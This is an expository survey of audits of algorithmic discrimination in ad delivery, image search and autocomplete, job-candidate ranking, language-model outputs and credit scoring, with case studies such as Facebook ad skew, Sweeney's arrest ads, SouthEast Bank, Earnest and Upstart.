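Here p is the share of women in the two audiences combined. If each ad reaches 1,000 people, and women make up 52% of one audience and 44% of the other, then p is 48% and z is about 3.6. By chance alone, z would be more than 1.96 from zero only about one time in 20. The test assumes independent observations, so it suits *reach*, the number of different people who saw an ad, better than *impressions*, the number of times the ad was shown, including repeats to the same person.

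Facebook does not report viewers' race, but it does report their location. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter file to build an audience of white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another, so they could infer a viewer's race from their location. For the housing ads, they also ran the test with the areas swapped, in case people in one area preferred a certain kind of home. About a tenth of the viewers were outside the chosen areas and could not be counted.

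To test the effect of budget, the team first ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the smallest budgets and under 45% at the largest. Only the budget changed, so the ad's content and targeting could not have caused the shift. This result provides the direct evidence for the price explanation that was missing from the earlier field test.

The researchers then kept the budget constant and changed the ads' content. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience of over 75% men, while an ad for cosmetics reached an audience of over 90% women. When the two ads contained only a web link and a blank picture, their audiences were 48% and 40% men. Adding back the text and headline made little difference, but adding back the picture restored the gap. When the researchers swapped the pictures on two ads that had been running for six and a half hours, their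 audiences reversed within an hour.

To test whether the software was adjusting to users' reactions to the pictures, the researchers made pictures that were 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the image data remained in the file. When the ads were open to all US adults, those with invisible "masculine" pictures reached audiences that were about 58% men, compared with 44% for invisible "feminine" ones. Visible versions gave much the same results. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images itself and predicted who would be interested.

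The team then advertised 11 kinds of job. Each ad linked to real vacancies and ran with five different pictures. The ads for lumber work reached an audience that was over 90% men and over 70% white. Ads for janitor jobs reached an audience that was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Women made up 85% of the audience for supermarket cashier jobs in the most extreme case, and Black users made up 75% of the audience for taxi jobs.

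Housing ads showed little skew by gender but a good deal by race. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. A neutral ad that linked to Google's home page reached an audience with about the same share of Black users as the luxury rental ads, so the ads for cheap houses were the ones that departed from the baseline. An auditor who assumed a 50% baseline would have concluded that the luxury rental ads were skewed instead.

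Equal budgets do not remove every effect of competition. In the example where rivals value women at 0.30, a second job ad that 3% of both men and women would click on has a total value of 0.35 for everyone, so it reaches both sexes. The original ad still reaches only men, even though the platform predicts no difference between the sexes for either ad. An ad that is slightly less appealing to everyone can therefore look as if the platform had judged it to be for men. This effect could not have produced the mostly female audiences for cosmetics and supermarket jobs, but it is a reason not to attribute every gap to stereotyping.

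When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. The company has since shifted its position. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) has a long chapter on reducing differences in delivery between demographic groups and a separate, short one on discrimination by advertisers. In response to the audits and a court settlement, Meta has also changed how it delivers housing, job and credit ads.

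### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Facebook's obvious defense of the lumber result is that more men may be qualified for lumber work, and that its software had detected this difference. US employment law gives employers some room to advertise according to genuine job requirements, so an audit that doesn't account for qualifications may find skew without finding discrimination.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) paired ads for jobs that required the same skills at employers with very different workforces. For example, someone who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries, but nearly all of Domino's drivers are men, while more than half of Instacart's are women. If a platform considered only qualifications, ads for the two jobs should reach the same mix of people. The researchers used company logos or pictures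 of offices to avoid hinting at gender. In February 2021 they ran three pairs of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn, with three separate audiences for each pair.

| Job | More male workforce | More female workforce | Facebook runs with a significant gap | LinkedIn runs with a significant gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
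| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith, a car dealer (women are 17.9% of sales staff in the trade) | Reeds, a jeweller (women are 62% of sales staff in the trade) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the gender differences between the ads' audiences matched those between the companies' existing workforces. Women made up a larger share of the audience for Instacart's ad than for Domino's, and for Netflix's than for Nvidia's.

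The goal set for these ads was to reach people likely to apply, and that goal could have caused the skew. The team therefore repeated the Facebook runs with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for every job. An employer who chooses the goal of finding applicants probably makes the skew worse, but Facebook's software also produced it when the goal was only to reach more people.

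The LinkedIn results are encouraging, though less conclusive than the table suggests. The only significant gap barely crossed the threshold, and nine such tests have more than a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm. But some of the samples were small, at around 350 to 520 showings per ad. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the county, which LinkedIn withheld for 31–43% of the viewers they checked. They would probably have spotted a skew as large as Facebook's, but could have missed a modest one. The comparison still suggests that ads can be auctioned without heavy skew.

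The design controls for people's qualifications but not their job preferences. If women on average prefer selling jewellery to selling cars, Facebook could argue that it predicted their preferences correctly.

### Colleges, and the person in the picture

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana and colleagues (2024) applied the method to race and to education, a field where seeing more ads can be harmful. For-profit colleges in the United States have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. Studies the researchers cite found that students at these colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

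The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. For example, they matched Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State, where 7% are. All the colleges offered online, part-time degrees and none was very selective, which reduced the chance that location or school grades would explain a difference in delivery. The first ads used the same headline and a picture of the campus or logo. The researchers ran each pair twice, swapping the areas from which they drew Black and white voters.

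In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad did, and the difference was significant in five. When the researchers switched to ads the colleges had used themselves, the gap grew and was significant for all three pairs. Those ads mostly pictured Black people at the for-profit colleges and white people at the public ones.

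They also tested three for-profit colleges from a government list of institutions sued or fined over deceptive marketing, pairing each with another school. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry's ad, compared with 44% for the ad for Colorado State, its pair. The gap was significant in two of the three pairs.

As before, competition, timing and targeting affected both ads in a pair equally. Familiarity with a college's name, or having relatives who went there, is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers tried to limit this effect by avoiding elite colleges and choosing viewers at random from states with no tie to the colleges. The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024. By then, Meta was correcting the delivery of housing ads and extending the correction to job and credit ads, but not to education ads.

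In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) found that Facebook showed an ad more to Black users if it pictured a Black person. It showed ads picturing children more to women, and ads picturing teenage girls more to middle-aged men. These effects come from the person pictured, not from the job or product advertised.

An employer may picture a Black woman in an ad to show that everyone is welcome, but Facebook's software may use the picture to predict who would like the ad, which can skew its audience. A biased employer who cannot select viewers by race in the targeting menu can also exploit this by choosing faces that influence who sees the ad.

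### Relevance as a defence

Platforms say they try to show people ads that interest them, which is usually hard to object to. In one test, Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums. White users made up an estimated 80% of the audience for the country music list and 13% for the hip-hop list. If tastes differ that much, most users got something they wanted, advertisers wasted less money, and no one lost an opportunity.

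Baumann and colleagues make this argument most carefully for jobs and other important ads, using a simulation. In their model, the platform shows a job ad whenever the advertiser's payment for a click, multiplied by the chance of a click, exceeds the value of the best alternative. With a payment of 0.20 and an alternative worth 0.03, the ad goes to anyone with more than a 15% chance of clicking. If rival advertisers raise the value of the alternative to 0.06 for women, the ad goes only to women with more than a 30% chance of clicking.

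The simulation then assigned different levels of interest to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In the most extreme version, the average chance of clicking was 4.8% for men and 0.5% for women. The platform predicted each person's chance exactly and still showed the ad to far more men. Requiring it to reach equal shares of both sexes reduced the value it gained from these auctions by about 4%. Requiring only that men and women who saw the ad click at the same rate reduced that value by about 0.01%. If women really are less interested, equal delivery means showing many of them an ad they will ignore instead of one they might have wanted.

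But the model assumes that the platform knows how interested everyone is. Real platforms estimate this from past behaviour, which partly reflects who saw such ads before. A woman who has never seen an ad for a mechanic's job can't have clicked on one, so there is little evidence that women like her would be interested, and the software shows the next such ad to men again. Imana and colleagues describe how the same process could affect ads for colleges. A Black user may receive a higher relevance score for a for-profit college because similar colleges spent years aiming their ads at Black people, some of whom responded. Their results fit that account, but they could not confirm it because Meta does not disclose the scores.

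When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on their ads, men and women clicked at similar rates before and after the swap, even though the audiences had reversed. The similar rates don't prove that Facebook had misjudged who was interested. A platform that shows an ad only to people above a certain chance of clicking can get similar click rates from men and women even when far fewer women are above that threshold. This happened in the simulation, where the predictions were perfect.

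If the group that sees the ad less has a higher click rate, that points to unequal treatment. Lambrecht and Tucker found this pattern for women. It suggests that women had to be more likely than men to click before they were shown the ad, as would happen if competition among advertisers made women more expensive to reach. The relevance defence does not cover this kind of skew, because the people who miss the ad are at least as interested as those who see it.

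Evidence is lacking on how people would have responded to ads they never saw. A platform could collect it by showing some ads to a random sample of the target audience. Ali and colleagues suggest doing this for housing, job and credit ads as a remedy for skewed delivery. It would also test the platform's predictions about who will respond.

Even accurate predictions about a group are a weak reason to hide a job opening from one of its members. Someone who wants to see ads aimed at other people can pick up a magazine written for those people. A Facebook user can delete some of the interests the company has recorded about her, but she cannot see or correct a prediction that she would not want to work in a lumber yard.

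### Who can correct the skew

A poorly designed rule for correcting skew can backfire. When Baumann and colleagues simulated strong competition among advertisers to reach women, the cheapest way for the platform to equalise delivery was to show the job ad to fewer men and no more women. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, a loss for one group that helps nobody. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of showings constant prevented this, and the platform bore the cost. The simulation held advertisers' bids fixed, whereas *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, a theoretical study of similar policies, allows for advertisers changing their spending in response.

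Advertisers can try to correct the skew by splitting their budget between separate campaigns for men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with their careers ad, but the platform rejected it because aiming a job ad at one sex breaks federal law. A rule that keeps employers from excluding women therefore also prevented the researchers from making sure that women saw the ad.

The same restriction does not apply to business-support ads, so the state agency whose ads Corpus and Koenecke studied had more freedom. Its Google Search campaign had no paired ad, so it is impossible to tell from the data, which cover April to November 2024, how much of the skew towards men came from predicted relevance and how much from competition. In January and February 2025, the researchers replaced the campaign with separate ones that also included users whose gender Google did not know. The skew fell, at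 a lower cost than targeting every group separately. US employers cannot do the same for job ads, so they depend on the platform to correct the skew.

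## Search results, suggested queries and ads shown beside a person's name

The audits of ad delivery counted who saw each ad. But when an employer looks up an applicant's name, an ad can harm the applicant rather than the employer who sees it. Such ads could reach Black and white searchers in equal numbers and still defame mostly Black people.

### Ads that suggest an arrest

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, first searched for a handful of names, including her own. Her name brought up an ad suggesting that she had an arrest record. Instant Checkmate, the public records company that placed the ad, had no arrest record for her in its database. It did have arrest records for two women called Kristen, but searches for their names brought up none of its ads.

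To test whether race made a difference, she started with 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names that American parents gave mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. She then collected the full names of 2,184 real people with those first names. Where she could find a photograph, 88% of the people with Black-associated names were Black and 96% of those with white-associated names were white. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site where Google also placed ads.

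Several companies advertised similar records, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest" in its ads. The comparison therefore covers that company's ads alone.

| Site | First name associated with | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters.com | Black people | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | White people | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black people | 366 | 335 | 92% |
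| Google.com | White people | 66 | 53 | 80% |

Sweeney used a chi-square test, whose statistic for two groups is the square of the z statistic used in paired-ad audits. It was 14.32 on Reuters and 7.71 on Google. Chance would produce values that large less than once in 1,000 tries and less than once in 100, respectively. The test assumes that searches are independent, which is doubtful because the ads varied widely by first name. On Reuters, 81% of the company's ads for people called Dustin, a white-associated name, suggested an arrest, compared with 25% for people called Imani, a Black-associated name. If people who share a first name tend to get the same ad, chance is a somewhat likelier explanation than the test implies, though probably still a poor one.

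The four-fifths rule gives a less stable result, which changes with the type of ad compared. For neutral ads, the better outcome, the rates on Reuters are 40% and 52%, a ratio of 77%, which is below the 80% warning line. For arrest ads, the rates are 48% and 60%, and the ratio of the unrounded percentages is 81%, just above the line.

On Google there was also a much larger gap in whether the company's ad appeared at all. It appeared for about 44% of the Black-associated full names and 5% of the white-associated ones. Some of this gap may come from the method. None of the company's ads appeared on Google for 16 of the 31 white-associated first names, although they did appear for those names on Reuters. A program rather than a person also ran more than 800 of the searches, so the Reuters result is safer to rely on.

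The youngest person whose name was in the study was a missing 11-year-old Black girl. The people in the sample had little legal recourse. An applicant who loses a job because of such an ad would have to prove that the employer used it, and US employment law protects people with arrest records more clearly than people who only seem to have them. The advertiser could also argue that its ads are protected speech.

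### Who chose the wording

Instant Checkmate's founders denied writing harsher ads for Black-associated names. They told Sweeney that they had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. In a reply quoted in lecture slides from Data Responsibly, Google said that its ad system "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose their own keywords. Both companies could be right, because Google's system also learned from users' clicks.

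An advertiser could supply several texts for the same search. Google's software showed them equally often at first, then showed the ones that drew more clicks more often. Suppose one text is about whether the person was arrested and another is neutral. For Black-associated names, searchers click on the arrest text 2.2% of the time and the neutral text 2.0% of the time. For white-associated names, the rates are reversed. After each round, the software multiplies each text's weight by its click rate, and the weights determine how often each text appears.

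| Rounds of learning | Arrest text's share, Black-associated names | Arrest text's share, white-associated names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% |
| 30 | 95% | 5% |

Two extra clicks per thousand showings are enough to produce almost complete separation. The arrest text would need a click rate of only 2.08%, against 2.00%, over ten rounds to reach the 60% seen on Reuters. The searchers need not be hostile, or even aware of a pattern in their clicks.

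Luck can't easily explain a consistent gap between Black- and white-associated names. An ad text may be shown more often because the first few searchers happened to click on it, but chance alone would scatter the arrest ads across both groups of names. The click explanation has a weakness too, because few people search for any one private individual. The software would have had to pool clicks across many names to learn much, and outsiders could not see whether it did. Sweeney also raised the possibility that Google's practice of storing recently used ads to serve them faster had favoured some texts.

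To separate these causes, she would have needed both the list of texts the advertiser submitted for each name and Google's record of showings and clicks. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search, so the searcher's history is an unlikely explanation. Her proposed remedy would work whatever the cause. The ad exchange would measure how often negative ads appear for each group of names, and mark down an ad at auction when the gap between groups grew too wide. This would require the exchange to classify names by race.

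The figures cover one advertiser in one month of 2012. Later ad audits have mostly examined who sees the ads, and much less often whom the ads are about.

### Who appears in the pictures

An image search for an occupation shows people pictures of who does that job. The possible harm is representational, meaning that it lies in how the pictures depict a group, not in anyone being refused a job. Whether the results count as skewed depends heavily on the baseline an auditor chooses.

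Researchers usually compare image results for an occupation with its workforce. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations in 2013 and compared the share of women with US labour statistics. The images followed the workforce fairly closely but slightly exaggerated its gender imbalances, so jobs held mostly by men looked even more male. Women were also slightly underrepresented overall, and would make up about 45% of the images for an occupation split evenly between the sexes.

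For some occupations, the gap between image results and the actual share of women was much larger. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) reports that women made up 11% of the images for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives, and 25% of the images for "author" but 56% of actual authors.

*An Image of Society* (Danaë Metaxa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 2020 data and added race. Women now made up 42% of the images for an evenly split occupation, so there was little sign of improvement. People of colour made up 16% of the images for an occupation in which they were 22% of workers.

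By far the largest study is *Online images amplify gender bias*, by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024). In August 2020 they collected Google's top 100 images for each of 3,495 categories of people, from bankers to neighbours, and paid more than 6,000 people to label the faces. They could match 685 of the categories to occupations in official US statistics. On their scale, the average occupation was about 54% male in those statistics and 57.5% male in Google's images.

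All three studies found an error in the same direction, averaging a few percentage points, which is much less than the CEO example would suggest. The large study also compared images with text from Google News, in which the same occupations leaned towards neither sex. This is partly because a writer can mention a doctor without mentioning the doctor's sex, while a photograph usually shows it.

Matching the workforce may not be the right goal. Results that matched it exactly would still show few women for jobs that few women have, perhaps because employers have kept them out. Kay and colleagues took no position on whether designers should correct for this. Munson told the University of Washington (2015) that he would feel better if designers were at least "making conscious choices".

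The word "person" avoids some of the difficulty, since about half of all people are women. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the word in each country's main language, using servers in 37 countries, and repeated the search three months later in 52 countries. They compared the share of men in the top 100 images with a World Economic Forum index of gender inequality. More unequal countries tended to have a higher share of men in the results. About 90% of the people pictured were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland.

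The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between countries. Much of the rest may be noise, since results for the same country correlated at only 0.60 across the two rounds, and Belgium's were about 70% women, which national equality would not predict. *Finding the white male* (2024) reports that Google's images for national parliaments also under-represented women, and tests whether the results follow the share of seats that women hold.

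Counting men and women also misses differences in how they appear. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined 657,035 images from Google and found that the women looked younger than the men. US census data show no systematic age gap between men and women at work. In sales, for example, women were slightly older than men in the census but looked younger in Google's images. But the census gives age by sex only for broad industries, so the researchers could not check individual occupations.

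### Whether the pictures change minds

Kay and colleagues showed people altered sets of results and found that their estimates of how many women did a job shifted by about 7% on average. People's existing estimates were quite accurate, so skewed results could make them worse. Metaxa and colleagues found that the race and sex of the people pictured also affected whether viewers felt they would belong in an occupation.

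Vlasceanu and Amodio came closest to measuring a decision. They showed 130 Americans images of people in four obscure trades, such as the peruker, or wig-maker. For some trades the images showed nine men for every woman, as in the most unequal countries, and for others they showed equal numbers. When asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the work, participants chose a woman 31% of the time after the male-dominated images and 58% of the time after the balanced ones. They were also more likely to choose a female applicant over a male one after the balanced images.

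The effect is large, but the design makes a large effect likely. Few participants can have had firm ideas about perukers, they made their choices straight after seeing the pictures, and nobody was actually hired. An employer hiring a nurse or an engineer, by contrast, has years of other evidence to draw on.

Familiar occupations produce smaller effects. In the 2024 experiment, 423 people looked up occupations in science, technology and the arts, using either Google Images or Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Those who had searched for images associated the occupations more strongly with one sex, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading news text made no difference. A test of unconscious associations found an effect in the same direction, still present relative to the control group three days later, but Guilbeault and colleagues treat that result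 as only suggestive.

The 2025 experiment, with 459 people, did much the same for age. On average, participants who had picked an image of a woman guessed that people in the occupation were 1.75 years younger than the control group did, and those who had picked an image of a man guessed 0.64 years older. But participants chose their own images, and some may have picked one that matched what they already believed. Across 54 occupations, people also recommended hiring at younger ages in those they associated with women, but this is a correlation, not an effect of seeing the images.

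Kay and colleagues found that people rate image search results for a job more highly when the sex of the person pictured fits the job's stereotype. A search engine that learns from its users' preferences would therefore drift towards the stereotype, even if its first results perfectly represented the workforce.

People who need a picture can now generate one instead of searching for it, and how often the images show women depends heavily on the generator. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compares two image generators on the same occupations, with Finnish labour statistics as the baseline. For occupations with a fairly even mix of men and women, 48% of Ideogram's images showed women, compared with 3% of DALL·E 3's. Even for jobs in which women are over 90% of the workforce, fewer than half of DALL·E 3's images showed women. Both companies presumably had access to a similar stock of online pictures,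 so a strong male skew was not inevitable. DALL·E 3 dates from 2023, and newer generators may behave differently.

### Suggested queries and offensive results

Search engines also suggest queries. Paul Baker and Amanda Potts (2013) typed the beginnings of questions about social groups into Google, such as "why do" followed by the name of a group, and collected 2,690 suggested endings. Suggestions about Black people and gay people were more likely than those about other groups to repeat a negative stereotype. Autocomplete draws on what other people have searched for, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody at Google wrote these suggestions. A displayed suggestion is easier to choose than a query the user has to type, so displaying it can lead to more searches for it, which can keep it on the list.

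The best-known account of offensive results is *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), by the information scholar Safiya Noble. In 2011, a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography at the top of the results, although the query contained no sexual terms. Noble argued that search engines are advertising businesses, and that those with money and technical skill can buy or engineer higher rankings, while Black girls have little say over the results for their own name. She therefore rejected the idea that such results merely reflect what people want.

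Makhortykh et al. (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, describe her method as qualitative content analysis of selected queries. This method establishes that Google returned these results, but not how common they were across all searches. Makhortykh et al. also reviewed the field and found few systematic studies of bias in image search, with fewer on race than on gender.

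Google dealt with offensive results and suggestions one query at a time. By August 2012 pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", but Noble found that searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned sexualised material. In December 2016, after *The Observer* reported that Google completed "are Jews" with "evil", the company removed the suggestion. The following year it gave users a way to report offensive suggestions. Yet in 2020 The Markup found that Google's keyword planner, which suggests search terms to advertisers, returned mostly pornographic terms for "Black girls", "Latina girls" and "Asian girls". Google then blocked the planner from suggesting terms for such phrases. Blocking works quickly on a phrase that a journalist has found, but it does not change the process that produced the suggestions.

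### When job candidates are the results

On sites such as Indeed and Monster, recruiters enter a job title and a location and get a ranked list of candidates. Someone listed on the fifth page has almost no chance of being considered.

Le Chen, Ruijun Ma, Anikó Hannák and Christo Wilson (2018) collected search results from Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 US cities, covering about 855,000 candidates. They inferred each candidate's sex from the first name. Among candidates with similar visible details, such as experience and education, women ranked slightly lower than men. The researchers also posted test résumés that differed only in the name, and found no sign that the sites used sex directly when ranking.

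Something other than the name must therefore explain the gap. It could be a detail the researchers could not see, recruiters' earlier clicks, or a difference in how men and women word their résumés. A small penalty matters most near the top of the list, because recruiters rarely read to the bottom. Choosing a fairness metric includes deciding how to weigh positions in a ranking.

### Results that depend on who is asking

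Almost all of this evidence concerns how search engines depict people, not whether they give different searchers different results because of race or sex. Sweeney cleared her browser before each search, and Guilbeault and colleagues used new accounts with no history, to keep personalisation from affecting the results, so their studies cannot test for differences between searchers.

There is little evidence on personalised search results, and it does not suggest heavy use of protected traits. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannák and colleagues created Google accounts that differed in one respect at a time, including age and sex, and ran the same searches from each. Personalisation changed about 12% of results, but the only causes they could detect were being logged in and the location of the searcher's computer. Location can stand in for race. Google has changed its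 search engine substantially since then, so the test is weak evidence about the current one. In the 2015 experiment, Google showed fewer ads for well-paid jobs to "female" browsers, but ads run on a separate system from search results.

AI-written search answers make discrimination from inferred traits a more pressing concern, because a person who asks a full question reveals more than one who types two keywords. They may mention a name, write in a dialect or state their identity outright. The system also writes a new answer each time, so two people can get different advice and have no list of links to compare. There is little direct evidence on these answers. Research on names and dialects has mostly tested language models without a search engine.

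In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, changing only the applicant's name. This is close to what happens when a user asks for help with a job application. Résumés for women's names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than those for men's names. When the researchers asked the model to score the résumés, it scored older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, though young women scored higher than young men. The names belonged to applicants in a prompt, not to users with accounts, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models.

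In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI varied the user's own name. They found no difference in the overall quality of ChatGPT's answers, and judged that fewer than 1% of the differences that did occur reflected a harmful stereotype. These results are somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and another language model did most of the judging.

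Research on dialect has produced more worrying results. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English and asked what kind of person would say them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although they said mostly positive things when asked directly about Black people. These results don't show whether the same associations affect what a search engine tells such a speaker about jobs, loans or colleges. An auditor could test this by sending the same question from matched accounts that differ only in the name or dialect, repeating it many times to allow for random variation in the wording of the answers, and comparing their substance.

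## Credit scoring and the variables that stand in for protected traits

Lenders can check their predictions against repayment records, but only for people who got a loan. Auditors of ads or search results rarely learn whether a prediction about a person was right. Despite the gap in lenders' records, it should therefore be easier to tell an accurate prediction from a prejudiced one in credit than in advertising, at least for borrowers.

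### How a score is made

A lender starts with records of past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew about the borrower at the time of application, such as income, debts and missed payments (the *predictors*), and what happened afterwards, usually whether the borrower fell seriously behind (the *label*). Software then looks for the combination of predictors that best separates the loans that went bad from the rest. In the traditional method, logistic regression, that combination is a weighted sum:

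log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of default, each x is a predictor, each b is its weight, and a is a constant. The three-digit credit score is a similar estimate on a different scale, reversed so that a higher number means a safer borrower. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, often built from hundreds of decision trees, in which the effect of one predictor can depend on the values of others.

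The estimate then feeds into the price. Take a one-year loan from a lender that pays c for its money and recovers a share s of the principal after a default. It breaks even at the interest rate r that satisfies:

(1 − p)(1 + r) + p × s = 1 + c

If c is 5% and s is 40%, an applicant with a 2% chance of default pays 6.3%. At a 5% chance the rate is 8.4%, and at 10% it is 12.2%. A lender that will not charge more than 10% therefore refuses anyone whose chance of default is above about 7%.

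Upstart is an American platform that assesses borrowers for banks. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), its model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, and a pricing engine converts those predictions into an annual rate. An applicant whose rate is above every eligible lender's maximum gets no offer.

A proxy can enter a credit-scoring model through the predictors, when a developer includes a variable closely related to race or sex, or through the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Massachusetts has alleged that Earnest, a student loan company, designed one of its models at least partly to replicate its earlier lending decisions. Labels based on such decisions reflect whom the lender used to favour rather than who repaid. Even a label that records real defaults partly reflects the lender's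 past conduct, because expensive loans are harder to repay.

The missing records also make a model's mistakes hard to correct. Suppose an old model overestimated the risk of lending to graduates of certain colleges, and the lender rejected most of them. The rejected graduates who would have repaid left no record of it, so the data for the next model contain little evidence that the old one was wrong. Relman Colfax (2022), in a later report under the same title, found this limitation in Upstart's data, which covered only loans that the platform had approved and the applicants had accepted. Lenders can estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but the estimates depend on assumptions. They can also approve a few at random to find out, but this costs money.

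### Where people studied

Young applicants often have short credit histories, so lenders look for other signs of future income, such as education. Disputes have mostly been about facts that describe an applicant's college rather than the applicant.

The US Department of Education publishes a *cohort default rate* for each college, the percentage of its borrowers who default on certain federal loans within three years of starting repayment. The government uses it to decide which colleges remain eligible for federal student aid. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2025) against SouthEast Bank, a lender in Tennessee, attributes high rates mainly to students who leave without a degree. A lender that uses this rate can therefore refuse a graduate because of defaults by classmates who dropped out.

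From December 2015 to April 2021, SouthEast refinanced student loans only for graduates of colleges whose default rate did not exceed the national average. Graduates of other colleges were ineligible regardless of their income or credit score. According to the government, the rule was up to 4.31 times as likely to exclude a Black graduate with a bachelor's degree as one who was not Black. It excluded up to 84.4% of majority-Black colleges, compared with at most 21.14% of others. SouthEast used each college's current default rate rather than the rate when the applicant graduated, so a 2016 graduate of Tuskegee University, a historically Black college, could apply only between October 2017 and September 2018.

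SouthEast also advertised to lookalike audiences built from its existing customers. The college rule may therefore have influenced who heard about the loans as well as who could get one.

The Justice Department announced that SouthEast Bank had agreed in January 2025 to pay $1.5 million, subject to a court's approval, to settle *United States v. SouthEast Bank*. The administration changed two days after the case began, and the government dropped the case that April (Gibson, 2026). No court approved the settlement or tested the allegations.

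Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model also used the default rate of an applicant's college, but only as one weighted input among several. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, both in approvals and in loan terms. It gives no figure for the gap.

The other allegations concern how the company ran its models. Earnest did not test them for disparate impact. Until 2018 its staff could override a score with little guidance, and could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Until June 2023 it automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. Staff who turned an applicant down chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the model used. An applicant could therefore lose points because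 of their college and receive a letter listing other reasons.

Earnest denied the allegations. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). It must also test its lending models for discrimination every year.

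### The dispute over Upstart

Upstart used to group colleges by the average admission test scores of their incoming students. A list published by Senator Warren's office in 2020 shows eight bands, with 999 colleges in the lowest and seven in the highest.

That February the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, tested the effect. It applied for dozens of loans as a fictional 24-year-old financial analyst in New York earning $50,000, changing only the college (KPBS, 2020). The loan was for $30,000 over five years (WSHU, 2020). The group calculated that the applicant would have paid $3,499 more as a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than as a graduate of New York University.

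The test shows that the college affected the price for this applicant. It does not show how much colleges mattered across Upstart's real customers, or whether Howard graduates were more likely to default than other graduates with the same finances. Upstart disputed the conclusions, but it dropped the test scores and began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also reduced one racial disparity by taking explicit account of colleges' racial make-up. If at least 80% of a college's students belong to the same minority group, the model compares its graduates' incomes with the average for such colleges. It treats a college whose graduates earn 10% above that average like any other college whose graduates earn 10% above the average for the rest.

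Upstart then agreed with the campaign group and the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It defined a close proxy as a variable useful mainly or only because it correlates with the trait. Some inputs revealed whether an applicant was 62 or older, but they also seemed to predict repayment for other reasons.

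That result does not rule out proxy discrimination, because Upstart's model combines inputs in ways the monitor could not test, and redundant encoding often works through combinations. The approval rate for Black applicants was still less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, low enough for the monitor to look for alternatives.

The monitor searched for less discriminatory versions of Upstart's model by removing variables and changing its settings. Two of the results show the trade-off when each is compared with the original model.

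| Measure | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in prediction error, in points on Upstart's scale | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Approval rate for Black applicants relative to white applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 90% |
| Loans that applicants would accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

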